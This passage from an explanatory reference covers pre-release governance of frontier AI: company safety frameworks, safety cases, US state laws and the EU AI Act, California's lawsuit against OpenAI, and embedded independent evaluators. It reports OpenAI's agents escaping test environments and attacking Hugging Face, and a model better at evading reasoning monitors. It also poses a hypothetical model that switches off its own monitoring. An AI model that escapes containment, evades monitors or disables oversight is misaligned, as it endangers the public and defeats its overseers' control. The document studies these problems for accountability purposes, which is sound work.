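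Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The older promise had been common among the leading developers. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short.

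The argument for the change is that pausing alone may achieve little. If Anthropic pauses and a less careful company takes its customers, the world gets a similar model with weaker protections, and Anthropic loses influence over how the industry develops. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is "significant", when a pause would hurt it most.

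Later events suggest that the promise matters less than either side of this argument assumes. The Greek site InfoCom reported that by late 2026 Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was independent of any safety incident. A company can therefore slow down without having promised to, but staff and outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

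Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was closer to a release gate in that, once a model reached one of its critical capability levels, a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework gave examples of internal councils that might do this but did not make clear who would settle a disagreement between them.

### If a competitor releases first

OpenAI's rule on competitors is the most detailed. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

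The requirement to stay more protective still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards fail against 1% of attackers and a competitor's fail against 10%. OpenAI could let its failure rate rise to 9% and still be the more protective of the two. If an attacker tries both models, with independent chances of success, the chance of succeeding with at least one would rise from 11% (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) to 18% (1 − 0.90 × 0.91).

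That example would probably break the most important condition, the one about overall risk. Lowering OpenAI's safeguards adds nothing to overall risk if every attacker who can get past them can already get past the competitor's. Whether that is true depends on how much the two companies' weaknesses overlap, which OpenAI would have to estimate while losing customers to the competitor. The duty to announce the change is valuable because outsiders could challenge that estimate.

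Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer. The company warned that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Anthropic's version 3, the company's lead over competitors affects whether it stops at all, whereas OpenAI's clause affects how strong its safeguards must be. Standards could gradually fall if developers used these clauses in turn, each citing the last one to weaken its rules.

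### Low scores for governance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study that reproduced Amazon's rules, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Its researchers based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. With each score, they gave relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

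Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which includes who decides, who can challenge a decision and what the company tells the public, was 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have earned 75%, so most of the missing rules already existed at some competitor. Matching the best scores for risk analysis and evaluation would have earned only 39%, perhaps because companies can copy a committee structure from other industries more easily than they can invent a good test.

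The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The researchers found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and left it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

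The scores measure documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful company with a vague one. The researchers acknowledge this, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their 75% ceiling is probably too high because it takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, much like reporting the best of 27 scores on Chatbot Arena. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so its ranking may no longer hold.

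### What a safety case adds

Most of these rules call for reports. A safety case goes further, because the developer has to argue from the evidence that the release is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

A safety case for an AI model usually relies on one or more of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. In the nerve-agent example from the start of this reference, a developer that claims its model cannot give working instructions needs a test result to support the claim. If nobody ran the test, a reviewer can see that the evidence is missing without knowing which tests the company considered. A table of scores would not reveal the omission.

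But this works better against missing tests than against withheld failures. Unless the case has to list every relevant test, a project lead can still cite only the ones that passed, as in the earlier worked example.

The other weakness is that the author wants approval. Skilled staff can probably write a convincing case for most models, including some unsafe ones. Suppose that 20% of candidate models are unsafe, and that the developer produces a convincing case for 98% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 20% to 17%. If an independent reviewer accepts 90% of the convincing cases for safe models and 30% of those for unsafe ones, the reviewer's approval lowers it further, to about 6%. (The figures are invented, but most of the reassurance will come from the reviewer whenever the author can argue well for either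 kind of model.)

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines concern training rather than release. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

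This is a sensible place for a gate, since the agent that reached a public chatbot eight days earlier was still in training. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. Transluce, one of OpenAI's new embedded assessors, will see some of the safety case documentation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

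### Independent validation in banks

US banks have long had to deal with model builders who want their models approved. A bank's model might be a formula that estimates how many borrowers will default, and an error in it can cost the bank billions. In 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on managing the risk of such errors.

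The supervisors wanted banks to have their models validated by people who had neither built nor used them and had no stake in the outcome. They called the aim "effective challenge" and thought it required the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence to force changes. Builders could do some of the checking themselves if someone independent critically reviewed their work. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, except under tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

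OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise to challenge a release. Its members may not have built the model, but they are company leaders, and the chief executive decides whether to reappoint them. The group may ask for an independent expert's opinion but does not have to. The chief executive can reject the group's objections, whereas under the banking approach a serious objection would by default restrict the model's use until someone fixed the problem.

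The comparison with banks is limited because a bank can check its predictions against thousands of actual defaults and learn whether its validators were right, while attempts to build a biological weapon are extremely rare. Few people outside the largest developers have enough experience with the newest models to validate them well, and those who do may have worked for a developer or hope to. These difficulties are reasons to give validators more time and evidence, but they don't justify letting the person responsible for the launch choose who reviews it.

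### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Better internal rules would not solve the problem of competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers could relax these limits as safeguards improve, but would have to demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold.

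The proposal addresses the weakness shared by all three companies' clauses on competitors. OpenAI cited its September pause, which it said had hurt its competitive position, and argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind. If every company has to stop at the same point, a careful one has less reason to lower its own standard. According to InfoCom, OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

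OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it called its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. For N pieces of text to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N) raised to the power −1/N.

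This continuous measure takes little compute, and a developer can calculate it before training a model to refuse anything. But it is a poor basis for a shared limit on its own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare across laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although the two models predict the word equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring per character on the same text, but they would also have to make sure the text was not in any model's training data.

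Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. For example, if GPT-5.4 Pro is the Thinking model with extra computation, the two have the same perplexity, but Pro may solve dangerous problems much more often. OpenAI wants developers to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect such cases. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

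OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. That is a good choice because many other safeguards depend on such monitoring. The threshold would be demanding for OpenAI itself. thezvi noted that in some of its own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Developers would have to agree on how much evasion is too much, preferably before any of them knows how its next model scores.

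## What the law requires before release: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

OpenAI's proposed industry-wide limits would need someone to enforce them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on what the developer of an advanced AI model must do around a release, but none requires the developer to ask permission first.

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a report on their tests and to tell the truth in it, but not to keep an unsafe model off the market. New York passed a law with that requirement in 2025 and removed it a few months later. EU law comes closest to imposing it today.

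California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

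| Question | California | New York (as amended) | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue |
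| What evidence is due by release? | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | Documented tests; a full Model Report from developers that signed the Code |
| Who sees it? | The public | The public | The public; an auditor later sees unredacted versions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Must it include unfavourable results? | Yes, in summary, if the test was part of the developer's own framework | The same | The same | Yes, under the Code, with sample answers |
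| Can the authority stop a release? | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it beforehand |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

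### A report by launch day

The state laws share most of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following one template. A developer must publish basic facts about a frontier model by the time it deploys the model, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers can publish this information in a system card.

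In 2025, Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch and defended the delay by calling the model a preview. A developer above SB 53's thresholds could not rely on that defence now, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with no exception for previews.

It is harder to tell whether SB 53 required a report for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released two months after the law took effect. The law requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. If Pro is the Thinking model with extra computation, OpenAI can argue that it did not modify the model, even if Pro is much better at dangerous tasks.

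The definition of deployment also excludes giving outsiders a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. That exception sensibly lets a developer send an unfinished model to METR or Apollo without publishing a report first. But a company might also claim the exception for a trial on ordinary users, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. A court would have to decide whether the main purpose was to evaluate the model or to offer a product.

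All three laws concern only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, nor would the failure to protect children that Meta found in an unreleased chatbot.

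### Whether a bad result has to appear

A large developer must summarise the results of the assessments it conducts under its own framework. In the earlier worked example, a developer ran five tests and showed the board only the two that the model passed. If the framework names all five tests, the public report must summarise all five results, and readers can check whether any are missing. They could not tell that three were missing if the framework promised only "appropriate testing". A detailed framework therefore serves partly as a trial register, but each company chooses how much detail to provide.

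SB 53 partly fills this gap by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a company writes that its tests "support the conclusion that the model cannot help build a nerve agent", but leaves out a test in which the model did help. The state could argue that the sentence is misleading because it presents part of the evidence as all of it. If the company writes only that the model passed two named tests, the state's case is weaker because that statement may be true.

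Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good rule because readers can at least see that something is missing. However, the law requires summaries, so a company can leave out details by writing a vague one, without having to disclose a redaction.

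Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

### Following your own rules

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in its statement of intent, not among the duties the law imposes.

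California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, including its process for reviewing test results before deployment. If the framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model without safeguards, the state can fine the company for releasing one without them. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and an employee or critic can point to the exact rule the company broke.

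But this duty only requires a company to do what its own framework says. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive reject his advisers' recommendation, so doing so would not necessarily violate SB 53. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Any statement it made in the meantime about following its framework would still have to be true.

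The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million. A developer that expects to lose more than $1 million by delaying a launch has little financial reason to obey SB 53, although it may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

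### What New York removed

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The prohibition applied whatever the developer's own framework allowed.

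Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird had said the original act would take effect on 19 March, so the ban on unsafe releases may formally have been in force for eight days.

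The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text and replaced it with text similar to California's law.

| Subject | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Test records | Keep tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
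| Honesty | No knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Public results | Publish the safety protocol, but not each model's results | Publish a summary of results by release |
| Court orders | The attorney general could seek them | Penalties only |
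| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments also improved the act by requiring a public summary of each model's results and by no longer making the state prove that a false statement was made knowingly. But they removed the duty to keep test records, which is a serious loss. Dated records could have settled whether xAI had its results when it decided to release Grok 4. The amendments also dropped the word "omissions", although many of the disputes since 2022 concern what a company left out.

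Hochul had a point about the ban, because developers cannot easily know in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk, especially for a disaster that has never happened. A cautious company might hold back a useful model while a reckless one released its model anyway. The usual answer is that courts already judge whether doctors, engineers and drug companies acted reasonably, and that industry standards gradually make "unreasonable" more precise. Keeping the ban and letting a regulator define the term seems better than dropping the ban, as New York did.

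Under the amended act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a release gate, but the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and people to contact, and does not have to include test results. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, and could use them to ask for more evidence.

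### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois copied the filing requirement and added an annual audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that no state had previously required one. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, release reports and honest statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Within 30 days of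 receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company ran five tests under its framework and reported only two. But the audit is annual, so the model may have been in use for months by then. The audit also checks compliance with the framework rather than safety, so a company that fully followed a weak framework and released a dangerous model would pass.

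The Illinois act sets no separate start date for release reports, so the duty to publish them appears to begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must summarise in these reports the results of assessments under their frameworks, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This gap may matter little in practice, because the biggest developers already need a framework in California.

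Federal law could override these rules. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at challenging burdensome state AI laws, according to Alston & Bird. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, document attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks.

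Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter promise to write a Model Report before they place such a model on the EU market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it meets the act's requirements.

A Model Report has to contain much more than an American release report. The main parts are:

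- a description of the model, including its capabilities, its tendencies and how the developer expects people to use it;
- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of its risk assessment and tests, with a description of the safeguards and their limits;
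- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one.

A company's account of its release decision could reveal an override. If OpenAI's advisers opposed a release and Altman approved it, OpenAI would struggle to explain how it reached the decision without mentioning their objection. But the Code does not expressly require companies to report dissent, so a company determined to hide the disagreement might describe only the procedure.

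The developer must also include at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random so that it cannot pick the most reassuring ones. Five examples will usually reveal a large misstatement but often miss a small one. If a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time, the chance that all five examples look harmless is about 8% (0.6⁵). At a rate of 5%, the chance is about 77% (0.95⁵). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for a larger sample.

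The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for accepting the risks. Google published its first public card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after launch. The Code did not exist yet, but the card would have missed even the extended deadline by a day.

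The public sees less than the regulator, because signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Under the EU system, a regulator receives detailed evidence, much as the FDA did in the antidepressant case, while under the American state laws everyone can read a summary.

### Stopping a release in Europe

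The Code also contains the nearest thing to a duty to withhold an unsafe model. A signatory promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which may mean restricting the model or not releasing it. But, as under the company frameworks, the signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

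Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the act. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

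These powers go well beyond those of the states, but the Office will normally use them after launch. A developer does not have to wait for the Office to read its Model Report before releasing the model. Allowing release before review is a reasonable compromise if the company can switch the model off, but much less reasonable if it has published the weights and cannot withdraw them.

The act is also stricter about omissions than the American laws, at least once the Office has formally requested information. A developer can then be fined for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". If it reported only two of its five results, it would risk a fine even if both were accurate.

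### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for hacking, which the company applied as a precaution. Fortune reported that month that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had then accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

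The Midas Project argued that once a model was rated High for hacking, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If both claims were right, OpenAI had violated its own framework, and SB 53 penalises such violations even if nobody is harmed.

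OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring these extra safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. It also accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Both sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what a sentence written by OpenAI meant. A court might read an unclear rule against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but it might also hesitate to penalize a company whose reading was plausible. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by clarifying the sentence before releasing the model. SB 53 would then have required it to publish the change with a justification.

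The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The public record does not show that he has accepted or rejected the complaint. His office sued OpenAI nine months later, but over a different event.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

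Two of the allegations resemble the earlier disputes about releases. The state claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If the state can prove this, OpenAI overrode an unfavourable result in deciding to continue testing, rather than in deciding to release a model. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has yet tested the evidence.

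The lawsuit concerns testing because the damage happened before any release, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have protected Hugging Face. The complaint acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models, but objects that it deliberately removes them for experiments. Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards when they measure a model's abilities, but they then need to run the model somewhere secure.

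This also helps explain why the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The complaint doesn't explain the choice, but the text of SB 53 suggests several reasons. An experimental model that nobody outside the company may use has not been deployed, so no release report was due. Under the law's most direct definition, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face was digital. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from internal use, but the state would have to connect the company's failings to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

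SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 does not rule out the remedies Bonta seeks, because it states that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law.

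Unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's main argument under this law is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure conditions under close monitoring. A business practice can also be "unlawful" because it breaks another statute, so the state could still use SB 53 to support this claim. Public nuisance law covers conditions that endanger or interfere with a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

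Much may depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI announced it in July as an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company has also called it a "warning shot". The state replies that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A general warning does not show that OpenAI expected this particular escape, so the alleged signs from the weeks before would be much better evidence.

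For the nuisance claim, the state will also want to show that the danger continues. It points to later attacks by OpenAI's agents and to OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since it could include both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a company. It would help to know how many incidents caused damage and how many happened after OpenAI strengthened its controls.

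OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. The first point is a weak defence, because the problem is no less dangerous for being common to the whole industry. The second is more relevant, because a court asked to order changes will want to know which ones OpenAI has already made.

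The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September. The office alleges that OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to share information. OpenAI may have legitimate grounds for withholding some documents, such as legal privilege, but a judge can now examine those grounds and order the company to hand over any documents they don't cover.

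## Independent evaluators and employees: who can make an unfavourable result known

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had tested its models before. The others are Transluce, a research lab that studies how to test and oversee AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. All four will send "embedded" staff, who work inside the company with material outsiders rarely see. ITPro quotes OpenAI as linking the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that six technology companies signed in September.

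Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can examine those procedures by testing the model alone.

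### What each evaluator may examine

Each engagement begins with an agreed scope. The table follows OpenAI's announcement, most of which thezvi quotes.

| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | Material OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and snapshots, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
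| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The evaluators have some freedom within these limits. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some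 findings.

As thezvi points out, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The closest thing to such a check is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the first assessment, a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

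### What Apollo could publish about a missing result

Apollo has disclosed its publication terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

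The rule is stricter for information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Suppose an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and staff left this result out of the summary they sent to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group before a release. What Apollo could publish would depend on how it found out.

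If Apollo found the failed test in the records it is allowed to examine, it could report that a test had elicited subversion. OpenAI could have the transcript removed as confidential, but readers would still see the conclusion, a note about the removal and Apollo's view of how much the removal mattered. To show that the test was left out of the summary, Apollo would also need to see the summary, and OpenAI's announced list of material for Apollo does not include release summaries.

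If Apollo learned of the omission only from an approved employee, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the employee had said. If OpenAI refused, the report could not include the remark, only the fact that OpenAI had declined to confirm information relevant to one of the four claims.

If an employee who was not on OpenAI's approved list contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a manager's omission would therefore risk exposure before sharing anything useful.

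Finally, Apollo might never see the result of the failed test. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though again not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The access also covers only agreed models and periods. If the test fell outside them, Apollo might not know to ask for it.

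The right to report a refusal is useful, but how useful depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an unconfirmed statement is both true and damaging. If OpenAI declines to confirm 70% of true and damaging statements and 20% of all others, a refusal raises that chance to 47% (0.14 ÷ 0.30). If it declines 70% of every kind, a refusal leaves the chance at 20%. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many confirmations it requested and received.

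### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements fall well short of that. She said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and "Nobody has access to internal Slack".

The lack of Slack access seriously limits any search for withheld results. An evaluator with access might have established how clearly OpenAI's staff had identified GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

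*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and can choose which staff the team meets. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who worked on such collaborations. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His former colleague Mikita Balesni said auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Both men may resent their dismissal, but Balesni was reporting what he saw, and the published terms support Korbak's view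 that the access is much narrower than an employee's.

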